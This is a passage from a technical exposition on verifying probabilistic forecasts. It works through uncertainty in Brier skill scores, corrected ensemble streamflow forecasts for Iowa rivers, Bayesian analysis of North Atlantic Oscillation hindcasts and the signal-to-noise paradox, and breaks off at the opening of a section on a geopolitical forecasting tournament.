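variance of Brier score = [average of (f − o)⁴ − (Brier score)²]/N

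*Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, in the manual for the METplus verification software, gives this formula in an expanded form that needs only averages of f, f², f³ and f⁴. An approximate 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The skill score is harder to estimate because its denominator also comes from the sample. The reference forecast is the event frequency in those same seasons, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Its Brier score is therefore slightly too good, which tends to make the skill score slightly too low. With a true skill of 0.2 and 48 pairs, this lowers the skill score by only about 0.02.

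The sampling variance is a much larger problem. If the squared error in a season is high partly because the event happened, the reference's error that season is usually high too, so the two errors partly cancel in the ratio. Allowing for this, the approximate standard error of the skill score is 1/(u√N) times the standard deviation of

(f − o)² − (1 − skill)(1 − 2q) o

The table applies this formula to perfectly reliable forecasts that follow a beta distribution. The last column gives the smallest sample size at which a skill score equal to the true value would be significantly above zero at the 5% level.

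| How often the event happens | True skill | Standard error, 48 pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.11 | 60 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 190 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 140 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.13 | 340 |

About half of all samples of the size in the last column would still fail to show the skill, so a careful evaluator would want larger samples. The results agree with Bradley and colleagues' 2008 conclusion that establishing skill for infrequent events takes a few hundred forecast-observation pairs, which for the September flow means a few hundred years of data.

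### From river flows to event probabilities

The Iowa group used an ensemble method that the US National Weather Service was adopting for seasonal river forecasts. A computer model of the river basin runs with observed weather up to the forecast date, so that it has realistic amounts of water in the soil, snow and river. It then runs forward repeatedly from that date, each time with the weather of a different past year. For the September 1965 hindcast, Hashino and colleagues used the weather from 1 September onward in 48 other years. Each run, called a trace, gives one possible September flow, and together the 48 traces give a probability distribution.

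Verifying a whole distribution against one observed flow is difficult. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2004), in *Distributions-Oriented Verification of Ensemble Streamflow Predictions*, simplify the problem by choosing a flow threshold. They compare the ensemble's probability of a flow at or below the threshold with whether such a flow occurred. They calculate the quality measures for thresholds over the whole range of flows. Hashino and colleagues used nine thresholds, from the flow the river stays below in 5% of years to the flow it stays below in 95%.

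The nine results all come from the same 48 seasons, so they are not independent evidence. But they show at which flows the forecasts are good, which a single score for the whole distribution cannot show.

*Summary Verification Measures and Their Interpretation for Ensemble Forecasts* interprets the skill scores based on the ranked probability score and its continuous version as weighted averages of the skill at each threshold. The two underlying scores are sums of Brier scores across thresholds, and dividing by the reference forecast's sum gives each threshold a weight proportional to its uncertainty, q(1 − q).

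A ranked probability skill score gives a weight of 0.25 to the median and 0.0475 to the 5% and 95% thresholds. With Hashino and colleagues' nine thresholds, the four most extreme would have 20% of the total weight, compared with 44% in the plain average that they used. The score can therefore be high even when the forecasts of drought and flood are poor.

### Low flows at Stratford and Jackson

Bradley (2008), in *Ensemble Hydrologic Forecast Verification*, gives the split of the skill score for forecasts of the lowest seven-day flow, issued on 2 April and based on hindcasts for about 50 years:

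| Event | Potential skill | Conditional bias | Unconditional bias | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, flow in the lowest 30% | 0.601 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.578 |
| Stratford, flow in the lowest 10% | 0.180 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| Jackson, flow in the lowest 30% | 0.441 | 0.009 | 0.119 | 0.312 |

At Stratford, the forecasts distinguished ordinary low flows well and extreme ones badly. Biases explain little of the difference, since potential skill was also much lower for the extreme event. In an earlier test, the same group also found very little skill for extreme low and high flows (Hashino, Bradley and Schwartz, 2002, *Verification of Ensemble Streamflow Forecast Alternatives for the Des Moines River Basin*).

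Only five of the 50 years fall in the lowest 10%. For reliable forecasts with a skill of 0.125, the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.12, so the Stratford result for extreme low flows is compatible with both no skill and a skill of 0.3. The standard error for the more common event is also about 0.12, which is small enough to leave no doubt that those forecasts were skillful.

At Jackson, farther upstream, the forecast flows tended to be much higher than the observed ones. The unconditional bias of 0.119 implies that the average forecast probability of a low flow was about 16 points below its actual frequency of 30%. Removing that bias alone would raise the skill score from 0.31 to about 0.43. When Bradley corrected the Jackson forecasts, the unconditional bias disappeared and potential skill rose.

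He also suggests using Bayes' theorem to calculate p(o = 1|f) from p(f|o = 1) and the historical frequency of the event. The resulting probabilities would be perfectly reliable if the forecaster knew the distributions exactly, but with only five droughts in the record, p(f|o = 1) is hardly known.

### Three ways to correct the traces

Hashino and colleagues' river model was too wet in some months and too dry in others. When they ran it from 1949 to 1996 with the actual weather, its September flows were 43% too high on average and its June flows 20% too low. They compared three ways of correcting each trace before calculating probabilities:

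- Event correction multiplies a trace by the model's past error for the weather year that drove it. If the model with the weather of September 1950 gave one and a half times the flow that the river had, every trace that uses that weather shrinks by a third.
- Regression replaces the flow in a trace with the average flow that the river had when the model simulated that amount. A smooth curve through the past pairs supplies the average.
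- Quantile mapping replaces the flow in a trace with the observed flow of the same rank. A flow that the model stays below in 30% of Septembers becomes the flow that the river stays below in 30% of Septembers.

All three methods raised skill in most months, and none was clearly best. Without correction, the August and September forecasts had almost no skill one month ahead, and the September forecasts had none at longer leads. With correction, every month had positive skill at the shortest lead.

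To decide which results were significant, Hashino and colleagues took a forecast that always gave the historical frequency and scored it on random samples of 48 outcomes. Its true skill is zero by definition, but its measured skill was 0.237 or more in 5% of the samples. A constant forecast can look skillful when a sample happens to contain few extreme flows. With 0.237 as the threshold, the forecasts for August to October were significant only after correction, and those for May and June were not significant with or without it.

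The standard is probably too strict. When an evaluator compares real forecasts with the historical frequency in the same 48 seasons, an easy sample improves both scores. The skill score can never exceed the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For a fairly common event, forecasts unrelated to the outcome will have a correlation above 0.24 in only about 5% of samples of this size, so even a skill score of 0.06 would be unusual by chance. Some of the May and June forecasts may therefore have had real skill.

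When given the actual weather, the model simulated flow best from April to September, but its forecasts had higher potential skill in the cold months than in summer and fall. The ensemble uses past years' weather rather than a forecast of the coming weather, so its skill has to come from the water already in the basin. That probably explains the difference, since summer flow depends more on rain that has yet to fall. In their 2002 test, Hashino and colleagues gave more weight to the traces whose weather matched an artificial climate forecast. This made the river forecasts much better only when the climate forecasts were highly skillful.

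### Why potential skill rose

The three corrections removed nearly all the unconditional bias, as intended. Hashino and colleagues were surprised that the corrections also raised the potential skill of the September forecasts for low and moderate flows. A correction that only shifted the forecast probabilities would have left the correlation, and therefore the potential skill, unchanged.

Quantile mapping shows why correcting the traces is different. It preserves their order, so counting the corrected traces below the river's 33% threshold is the same as moving the threshold and counting the raw traces below the model's own 33% threshold. In a model that is 43% too wet, few September traces fall below the river's threshold, so the raw probability of a low flow is often near zero in both dry and wet years. With the model's higher threshold, the probabilities vary more from year to year, and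 the variation reflects how dry the basin was.

The conditional bias hardly changed, and sometimes grew, for the same reason. None of the three methods compares the forecast probabilities with the frequencies that followed them. Hashino and colleagues suggest a second correction, applied to the probabilities, which could remove both kinds of bias. But the forecaster would have to estimate it from the same 48 pairs.

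### Equal skill, different sharpness

For September flows, regression was the main exception to the methods' generally similar skill. It did much worse than event correction and quantile mapping at the 5% and 10% thresholds because its curve fitted low flows badly. The other two methods had similar skill at most thresholds, but quantile mapping gave sharper forecasts above the lowest thresholds.

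Multiplying out the first two terms of the skill score shows how this can happen:

skill score = 2 r (s/√u) − (s/√u)² − (m − q)²/u

The first term is related to discrimination and the second to sharpness. Suppose that two unbiased methods both have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcomes, and that s/√u is 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. Their skill scores are 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 and 1.26 − 0.81 = 0.45. The scores are equal because skill is highest when s/√u equals r, and one method is 0.2 below that value while the other is 0.2 above it. The first method's forecasts are too cautious, since the event frequency changes by 14 points for every 10-point change in the forecast. The second method's forecasts are too bold, since the frequency changes by only about 8 points.

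Hashino and colleagues then asked which forecasts would serve someone who acts, for example by saving water, when the probability of a flow in the lowest third exceeds a trigger. Event correction had slightly higher skill for this event. With a high trigger, quantile mapping caught many more of the low flows but also produced a larger share of false alarms. When they plotted the two rates against each other for every possible trigger, quantile mapping's curve was as good as event correction's or better. They concluded that a decision maker who chose a suitable trigger might strongly prefer quantile mapping despite its lower skill score.

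The curves are better evidence for this than the sharpness is, because they show only how the forecasts rank the years, and any real advantage has to come from better ranking. Stretching all the probabilities away from the average makes forecasts sharper, but a user who adjusts the trigger to match acts in exactly the same years.

The hit rates are based on about 16 low Septembers in 48 years. Catching or missing one more drought changes a hit rate by six percentage points, and a hit rate of 60% has a standard error of 12 points. The two methods were scored on the same droughts, so the difference between them is more certain than either rate, but Hashino and colleagues give no interval for it. They also fitted the regression curve and the rank mapping to the same 48 years they used to score the forecasts, which may have helped those two methods a little. Event correction did not have this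 advantage, because the ensemble for a given year never includes that year's weather.

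## Twenty winters of North Atlantic Oscillation forecasts

The Des Moines hindcasts covered 48 years, but hindcasts of whole winters usually cover only 20 or 30, because each extra year requires many more runs of a global climate model. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, fitted a model of the joint distribution to 20 winters of hindcasts and used it to calculate how uncertain each measure of hindcast quality was.

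The forecasts were of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between the Azores, where pressure is usually high, and Iceland, where it is usually low. The usual measure is the difference in sea-level pressure between the two places, averaged over December to February. When the difference is large, strong westerly winds bring mild, wet air and storms to northern Europe. When it is small, the westerlies weaken and cold air arrives there more easily. Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, call the oscillation the most important influence on how Europe's seasonal climate varies.

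For many years seasonal models had no significant skill at predicting the winter oscillation, and according to *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019), by Strommen and Palmer, most experts thought the oscillation was inherently chaotic. In 2014 Scaife and colleagues at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, reported skillful hindcasts from the GloSea5 system. It made 24 runs for each winter from 1992 to 2011, all starting between 25 October and 9 November. Over the 20 winters, the average of the 24 runs had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed oscillation.

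### Six parameters for 25 numbers

Each winter supplies 25 numbers, one from each of the 24 runs and one observation. That is too many to estimate their joint distribution by counting how often each combination occurs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Even if an evaluator recorded only whether each number was above or below average, the table would have 2^25 − 1 free probabilities, about 33.5 million, to estimate from 20 winters. Assuming a joint normal distribution reduces this to 350 parameters (25 means, 25 variances and 300 covariances), which is still too many to estimate from 500 numbers.

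Siegert and colleagues therefore also assumed that the 24 runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would make no statistical difference. All the runs then share one mean and one variance, every pair of runs has the same covariance, and every run has the same covariance with the observation. With the mean and variance of the observations, that makes six numbers, which they expressed as a signal-plus-noise model. For an observation o and a single run f,

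o = m(o) + s + e

f = m(f) + β s + n

The constants m(o) and m(f) are the long-run means. The signal s is the part of a winter's departure from average that the runs and the real atmosphere share. The weather noise e is the rest of the real departure, and the model noise n is different in every run. The damping factor β is how strongly the runs respond to the signal, with 1 for the same response as the real atmosphere. The signal and the two kinds of noise are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations S (signal), W (weather noise) and M (model noise). It follows that

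- variance of the observations = S² + W²
- variance of a run = β²S² + M²
- covariance of two runs = β²S²
- covariance of a run with the observations = βS²

These four equations have four unknowns. Dividing the third by the fourth gives β, and dividing the fourth by β gives S². The signal is therefore mostly a convenient way to write the covariances, and nobody can observe it directly. Siegert and colleagues warn that it depends on both the forecasting system and the observations, so another climate model could have a different signal for the same winters.

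The parameters show at once what kind of quality the forecasts have:

- The forecasts have skill if neither β nor S is zero. (With a negative β they would be informative but backward.)
- They are perfectly reliable if m(f) = m(o), β = 1 and M = W. A run is then statistically indistinguishable from the observation, and a user can treat each one as a possible winter.
- They have the right climate if m(f) = m(o) and β²S² + M² = S² + W². They then produce each kind of winter as often as nature does, though not necessarily in the right years.

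The simplest way to estimate the parameters is to put the sample variances and covariances into the four equations. The average variance of the runs around their winter's mean was 62.2 squared hectopascals (hPa, the unit of air pressure on weather maps), which estimates M². Averaging 24 runs leaves a twenty-fourth of that variance, or 2.6. The 24-run averages had a variance of about 5.2, so the other 2.6 is the variance of the model's signal, β²S². The covariance of these averages with the observations was 11.55, so β is 2.6/11.55 = 0.23 and S² is about 50. Subtracting S² from the observations' variance of 67 leaves 17 for W².

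On these estimates, the signal accounts for three-quarters of the variance of real winters but only 4% of the variance of a model run, and a very large ensemble would have a correlation of 0.87 with reality. Few meteorologists would believe these estimates, which depend on the small difference between 5.2 and 2.6. Twenty winters are too few to determine that difference well.

### Priors and posteriors

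Bayesian estimation starts with a probability for each possible value of an unknown quantity. This is the prior, and it expresses what an analyst thinks before seeing the data. The analyst multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that value were true, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities. (Likelihood has its usual statistical meaning here, not Murphy and Winkler's.)

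Suppose that the true correlation could only be 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and that earlier studies led an analyst to give these values probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The analyst then sees a sample correlation of 0.62 over 20 winters. With the standard approximation for the likelihood, the calculation is:

| True correlation | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
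| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.011 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.231 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.168 | 41% |

The average estimate rises from 0.37 before the data to 0.52 after, which is still below the sample value. If the same correlation had come from 200 winters, the posterior probability of 0.7 would have been over 99%, and the prior would hardly have mattered.

Siegert and colleagues did the same for six parameters and 20 unknown winter signals at once. No formula gives the posterior here, so they used a standard computer method to draw 100,000 random sets of parameter values, with a frequency proportional to their posterior probability. Since every score follows from the joint distribution, an evaluator can calculate any score for all 100,000 sets and use the spread to measure its uncertainty.

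### How uncertain the correlation is

For positive β, the correlation between the average of R runs and the observations is the product of two factors:

correlation = √[β²S²/(β²S² + M²/R)] × √[S²/(S² + W²)]

The left factor is below 1 because some model noise remains after averaging, and more runs bring this factor closer to 1. More runs don't change the right factor, which is below 1 because real winters contain weather noise.

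From the 100,000 sets, Siegert and colleagues answered three different questions about the correlation:

| Question | Center | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the true correlation, over infinitely many winters? | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.68 |
| What would the sample correlation be in another 20-year period? | about 0.42 | −0.09 to 0.79 |
| What would it be for the same 20 winters with 24 new runs? | about 0.5 | 0.11 to 0.78 |

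The true correlation is almost certainly positive, so the system had skill. But testing an identical system on another 20 winters could easily give a correlation near zero or near 0.8 by chance alone. Two systems with sample correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 may therefore be equally good.

The other parameters indicate a reliability problem. The posterior probabilities that β is positive and that it is below 1 were each 99%. About 90% of the posterior lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so the runs almost certainly contain a damped version of the signal. They also appeared noisier than the real atmosphere, with a probability of 92%. These two faults nearly cancel in the overall variability, which was 8.25 hPa for the runs and 7.97 hPa for the observations. Comparing only p(f) with p(o) would therefore have revealed little wrong apart from a bias of about 2.5 hPa.

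### The signal-to-noise paradox

The average posterior values of the three standard deviations were 4.66 hPa for the signal, 6.26 hPa for the weather noise and 8.03 hPa for the model noise. For illustration, take 0.5 for the damping factor, the middle of its likely range. The variance of a 24-run average is then

0.5² × 4.66² + 8.03²/24 = 5.43 + 2.69 = 8.12

and its standard deviation is 2.85 hPa. The observations have a standard deviation of 7.80 hPa and a covariance with the average of 0.5 × 4.66² = 10.86, so

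correlation with reality = 10.86/(2.85 × 7.80) = 0.49

A further run of the same model has a standard deviation of 8.36 hPa. Its covariance with the average is only 5.43, because both contain the damped signal:

correlation with a further run = 5.43/(2.85 × 8.36) = 0.23

The model therefore predicts the real atmosphere better than it predicts itself, which climate scientists call the signal-to-noise paradox. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

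| Runs in the average | Correlation with reality | Correlation with a further run | Either one, if the model were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 132 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Infinitely many | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

A single run correlates twice as strongly with the real winter as with another run, although both correlations are weak. The real winters contain the full signal, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.66/6.26 = 0.74. A run contains half the signal and more noise, with a ratio of 2.33/8.03 = 0.29. Averaging many runs removes the noise and leaves the damped signal. The damping doesn't lower the correlation, because multiplying a series by a constant leaves its correlations unchanged, but the damped model needs about 158 runs to match the correlation that a perfect model would reach with 24.

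Researchers had often taken a model's skill at predicting its own runs as the upper limit on how predictable the real world is. In this example that limit would be 0.28, less than half the true limit. Bröcker, Charlton-Perez and Weisheimer (2023), in *A statistical perspective on the signal–to–noise paradox*, point out that the result is a paradox only if one assumes that model runs and observations are interchangeable.

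In 2014 Eade and colleagues proposed a measure of the paradox, the ratio of predictable components. It divides the correlation between the average of the runs and reality by the ratio of the average's standard deviation to that of a single run. A value above 1 indicates the paradox. The example gives 0.49/0.34 = 1.4, and Eade and colleagues found about 2 for the actual hindcasts. But even a perfect model with 24 runs would have a ratio of 0.93 here, because leftover noise in the average inflates the denominator. Siegert and colleagues therefore compared the signal-to-noise ratios directly, and found a 99% probability that the model's ratio was lower than the real one.

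### Turning the runs into a usable forecast

Because the model describes the whole joint distribution, it also supplies p(o|f), which a forecaster needs for recalibration. If the parameters were known exactly, the calibration function would be a straight line. The average observation after a 24-run average of f̄ is

m(o) + b [f̄ − m(f)], with b = βS²/(β²S² + M²/24)

In the example, the slope b is 10.86/8.12 = 1.34. When the runs average 3 hPa above their usual level, the best forecast is 4 hPa above the observed average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 hPa. The raw runs give a forecast 3 hPa above their own, biased average, with a standard deviation of 8.0 hPa. The raw forecasts stay too close to their average, as did the averaged guidance for Oklahoma City, whose slope was 1.09.

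An ordinary regression on the 20 winters gives a much steeper slope of about 2.2. Siegert and colleagues compared such a regression with a Bayesian forecast that averages over all the likely parameter values, and with a forecast that always gives the long-run distribution. They predicted each winter from the other 19. The Bayesian forecasts were more cautious. Their centers varied less from year to year, with a standard deviation of 3.0 hPa compared with 5.1 hPa for the regression, and they were wider on average, at 7.5 hPa compared with 6.6 hPa.

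The ignorance score is a version of the logarithmic score for continuous quantities, and lower is better. It averaged 5.46 for the long-run distribution, 5.24 for the regression and 5.02 for the Bayesian forecasts. The difference between the last two scores means that the Bayesian forecasts gave the observed values about 16% more probability density than the regression did, on a geometric average.

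This is weak evidence that the Bayesian method is better. The standard errors of the three scores are between 0.41 and 0.62. Siegert and colleagues give no standard errors for the differences between the scores, which are probably more certain. The regression gave the outcome a higher density in most winters, but the Bayesian forecasts scored better overall because they did better in the few winters far from average. If those winters had been ordinary, the regression might have scored better.

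### How much depends on the assumptions

The posterior estimate of 0.42 is well below the sample correlation of 0.62, largely because of the prior. The prior for the correlation had a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.3, which matched the range of earlier studies. A standard confidence interval, which uses no prior, would run from 0.24 to 0.83. The Bayesian interval, 0.19 to 0.68, has nearly the same lower end but a much lower upper end. The prior therefore has little effect on the finding that the forecasts have skill, but it is a large part of why that skill is estimated to be moderate.

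To test this, Siegert and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other priors. The posteriors differed, though less than the priors did. Even with an optimistic prior that peaked at a correlation of 0.7, the posterior peaked at about 0.5, below both the prior's peak and the sample correlation. The formula for the correlation suggests why. About half the variance of the 24-run averages is leftover noise, so the left factor is about 0.71. For the correlation to reach 0.62, the right factor must be about 0.87, the implausible value from the simple estimates. The priors for the standard deviations make such a strong signal unlikely.

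Priors that look neutral for the parameters do not avoid the problem, because they can imply a strong and unreasonable assumption about forecast skill. Siegert and colleagues first gave equal probability to every standard deviation from 0 to 30 hPa and to every β from −1 to 2. The implied prior distribution of the correlation had peaks near +1 and −1. Because the signal and the weather noise had the same range, the signal was larger half the time, and a large ensemble would then have a correlation above 0.71 or below −0.71. These priors also implied a probability of over 60%, before any data, that the model's signal-to-noise ratio was too low. The priors that Siegert and colleagues finally used reduced this to about 50%.

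The evidence for a damped signal is also sensitive to the prior. Under the most pessimistic prior tested, with an expected correlation of about 0.3, the probability that the model's signal-to-noise ratio was too low fell from 99% to 85%. A weak signal in the model is less anomalous if real winters are hardly predictable.

A check on the method gave a more worrying result. Siegert and colleagues replaced the observations with one of the model's own runs, which made the "truth" exchangeable with the other runs by construction. The analysis should have found no particular sign of damping, but it gave a 95% probability that β was below 1 and an 85% probability of a signal-to-noise anomaly. They suggest that the runs may not be exchangeable after all, because the runs started on three different dates. The result could also be chance, since a sound method would give a probability of 85% or more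 for roughly one run in seven. Repeating the check with each of the 24 runs would help to decide between these explanations. For now, the 99% found for the real observations probably overstates the evidence.

A simpler check without a prior still supports damping. For a reliable 24-run ensemble with this much leftover noise, the regression slope should be about 0.5. The estimate is 2.2 with a standard error of about 0.66, so it is about 2.6 standard errors too high.

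The assumption of a normal distribution is another weakness of the model. The last three winters in the sample were all far from average, and Siegert and colleagues think these explain why the same 20 winters gave a higher predicted correlation (about 0.5) than arbitrary ones (about 0.42). They expected the correlation to fall below 0.62 once the oscillation behaved more normally. Their model also leaves out trends, links between successive winters, and year-to-year changes in the spread of the runs. Including these would require more parameters, and they questioned how much anyone could justifiably infer from 20 years of data. Using other definitions of the oscillation, such as one based on pressure readings from Lisbon and Reykjavik, made almost no difference to the correlations and signal-to-noise ratios.

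### Longer hindcasts

All these calculations assume that skill stays constant over time. Weisheimer, Decremer and colleagues (2019), in *How confident are predictability estimates of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation?*, tested this with hindcasts for the 110 winters from 1900 to 2009. They used 51 runs of an ECMWF atmospheric model with observed sea temperatures. Over the whole period, the correlation was 0.31 and the ratio of predictable components was 1.02, so there was no paradox.

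In a moving 30-year window, the correlation was relatively high in the early and late decades of the century and low from the 1950s to the 1970s. The ratio was close to 1.5 in the latest window and below 1 in the middle of the century, when the runs were overconfident. The differences in skill between decades were only marginally significant on their own, though Weisheimer and colleagues note that they coincide with known changes in the atmospheric circulation. A few extreme winters contributed most of the skill, especially those that began in 1939, 1940, 1976, 1988 and 2009. The winter of 2009 had the most negative oscillation in the record and is one of the three that fit the normal assumption poorly in the GloSea5 sample.

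The average of the 51 runs also had a correlation with single runs of 0.25 when the average excluded the run in question and 0.31 when it included it. Weisheimer and colleagues prefer to include the run because the ratio for a perfect model is then exactly 1, and on that basis the model predicts reality and itself equally well. Excluding the run seems fairer, since the real observation is never part of the average. The correlation with observations is then 0.06 higher than the correlation with single runs, but the standard error of a correlation over 110 winters is about 0.09, so the long record shows no clear anomaly with either method.

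Shi and colleagues had argued in 2015 that apparent underconfidence of this kind merely suggests that the sample is too small. Siegert and colleagues disagreed, because their 20 winters gave a high probability of an anomaly. But that probability accounts only for the chance variation in the signal-plus-noise model. If the atmosphere is more predictable in some decades than in others, 20 consecutive winters can give a precise estimate that does not hold for other periods.

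### Larger ensembles

With a fixed computing budget, a forecasting center must choose between more runs and more winters. Using the parameters of the worked example, a budget of 480 runs gives:

| Design | Expected correlation | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 winters, 48 runs each | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 20 winters, 24 runs each | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 40 winters, 12 runs each | 0.42 | 0.13 |

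Adding runs improves the forecasts, while adding winters gives better evidence that they are good. Siegert and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations.

Comer and colleagues combined several sets of hindcasts from an updated version of the Met Office system into a much larger ensemble, with 132 runs for each of the 23 winters from 1993–94 to 2015–16. The correlation was 0.44, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.74. They estimated the limit for infinitely many runs at 0.46, so more runs would barely increase the correlation. The new correlation is close to the Bayesian estimate of 0.42 and well below 0.62. This suggests that the original 24 runs were somewhat lucky, although the test is not independent because 19 of the winters are the same.

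The signal in these runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 hPa and the noise 7.5 hPa, so the signal was 0.31 of the total variability. To match the limit of 0.46, the model would need a signal of 3.9 hPa. The ratio 2.5/3.9 corresponds to a damping factor of about 0.64, within the range that Siegert and colleagues found. Reducing the noise to 4.9 hPa would also match the limit, but the model's winters would then vary far less than real ones. Comer and colleagues conclude that the signal is too weak, and that strengthening it would correct the problem without reducing the noise.

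The evidence for the anomaly is weaker than in the 2014 hindcasts, despite more than five times as many runs. When Comer and colleagues resampled the 23 winters, the anomaly reversed in 21% of the samples. They found stronger evidence in the 11 winters with the strongest El Niño or La Niña conditions, where the correlation was 0.72 and the anomaly appeared in over 99% of samples. The forecasts had no skill in the 11 most neutral winters. But resampling 11 winters is a poor guide to uncertainty. The usual formula for a correlation of 0.72 over 11 cases gives an interval from 0.21 to 0.92, much wider than the 0.58 to 0.84 they got from resampling. The lower end of the wider interval is below the model's own ratio of signal to total variability.

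The large ensemble also tests the assumption of constant noise. The runs spread out more in winters when their average was low (correlation −0.73). This is partly because the pressure pattern shifts eastward, away from the fixed measuring point in the Azores. The forecasts could identify winters in the top fifth of the oscillation but not in the bottom fifth, a difference that neither the correlation between forecasts and observations nor the signal-plus-noise model can express. Comer and colleagues found some support for a single-peaked distribution. The 86 observed winters in their longer record seem to have two peaks, but random samples of 86 from over 3,000 model winters can also appear to have two, although the full set has one.

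### Whether the signal is really too weak

Other forecasting systems show the anomaly too. Baker, Shaffrey and colleagues (2018) found that five seasonal systems had skill in forecasting the winter oscillation and that four of them were underconfident. The systems tended to succeed in the same winters, so their results are far from independent. A later study of seven systems by Baker, Shaffrey and colleagues found that the good forecasts came in winters with strong tropical forcing, generally El Niño or La Niña.

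Evaluators disagree partly because they test for the anomaly in different ways. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the runs matches the typical error of their average. Weisheimer and colleagues compared the two in ECMWF hindcasts for 1981 to 2009 and found a good match over the North Atlantic, although errors were slightly larger than the spread in places, a sign of overconfidence. The ratio of predictable components, however, indicated underconfidence around Greenland.

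A short calculation reconciles the two results. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts* (2024), by Roberts and Vitart, links the ratio to two simpler checks: whether the spread equals the error, and whether the runs vary as much as the observations. For a large ensemble, let v be the variance of the average, r its correlation with the observations, and A and B the total variances of the runs and the observations. The squared spread is A − v, and the squared error is B + v − 2r√(Bv). If A = B and the spread equals the error, then √v = r√B, so the average's share of the total variability is r and the ratio is exactly 1. Any other value means that one of the checks has failed or the sample is too small. When the spread matches the error and the correlation is modest, a ratio above 1 means the observations varied more than the runs.

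Comer and colleagues found that the observed standard deviation of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation was at the 94th percentile of what their model would produce in 23 winters. The model may vary too little, or recent decades may have had an unusual number of extreme winters. Extreme winters raise the variance of the observations and, if the model gets their direction right, the correlation between forecasts and observations.

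In the GloSea5 hindcasts, by contrast, the runs varied about as much as the observations. Their spread was 7.9 hPa and the error of their average was about 7.0 hPa, so the runs were spread too widely. But over 20 winters that error has a standard error of about 1.1 hPa, so comparing spread with error would not by itself detect the problem that the regression slope shows.

Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, replace the correlations with proper scores. They compare the skill a forecast would have if its own runs were the truth with the skill it could achieve after recalibration. For ECMWF hindcasts of the oscillation from 1981 to 2009, the usual ratio was 1.29, with an interval from −0.07 to 2.20, which is too wide to be very informative. A version that uses the continuous ranked probability score gave 1.02, with an interval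 from 0.97 to 1.20. They read the second result as much clearer evidence that reality was about as predictable as the model's runs. However, the 29 winters are compatible with both no anomaly and a strong one, because simulated data with a strong anomaly (a usual ratio of 1.52) gave only 1.17 on the new measure in their own tests, which is inside the interval.

### Alternative explanations

If the anomaly is real, something in the models must weaken the signal or add noise. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of nearly 40 specialists in Oxford in September 2023. The proposed causes included weak links between the tropics and the North Atlantic, poor simulation of how the ocean and atmosphere interact, and too little feedback from small weather systems to the large-scale winds. Many of these could result from model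 grids that are too coarse. The participants agreed that the problem remained unsolved after a decade of debate and probably had no single cause. They also recommended regressing the observations on the average forecast and using the slope as a simple test for a missing signal.

In the signal-plus-noise model, runs are normally distributed around a predictable value. Strommen and Palmer proposed a different statistical model, in which the atmosphere switches between a few persistent patterns, called regimes. The workshop report compares a regime to a valley in which the atmosphere tends to stay, and suggests that the valleys in climate models are too shallow. Runs would then leave a regime too easily, and the forecasts would contain too much noise even if the patterns were right. Comer and colleagues think their results make this explanation unnecessary, because a stronger signal alone would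 make the climate model's variability realistic. Their results do not rule out the regime model, even if these data can be explained without it.

Machine-learning models offer a new kind of evidence because they learn from past weather instead of calculating it from physical equations. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) tested one such model, GenCast, on 20 years of the oscillation. Its correlation was 0.37 when sea-temperature anomalies were held at their starting values and 0.42 when observed sea temperatures were used, against 0.25 for ECMWF's physics-based system. With so few winters, these differences could easily be due to chance. GenCast's signal was weak, like that of the physical models, so the equations and coarse grids of conventional models probably don't fully explain the weakness. However, a machine-learning model trained on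 short-range weather could have a similar fault for different reasons.

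## A geopolitical forecasting tournament and the bias, information and noise model

A model much like the one for the winter oscillation can describe people who forecast political events. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world affairs. Five university-based groups competed on the same questions. The forecast horizons ranged from a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, which it did not.

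The Good Judgment Project won every year. Its forecasters were volunteers who could revise their probabilities whenever they liked. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) counts more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years, and finds that forecasting skill was consistent over time. The project tried three ways of improving forecasts:

- Training was a tutorial on probability. It advised people to ask how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.
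- Teaming put forecasters into online groups that debated one another's predictions.
- Tracking took the top 2% of forecasters each year, called them superforecasters, and put them into elite teams for the next year.

The project randomly assigned people to training and teams, but it selected superforecasters for their performance. On the same 140 questions, a month before the outcomes were known, the superforecaster teams had a Brier score of 0.08 and untrained individuals had 0.19.

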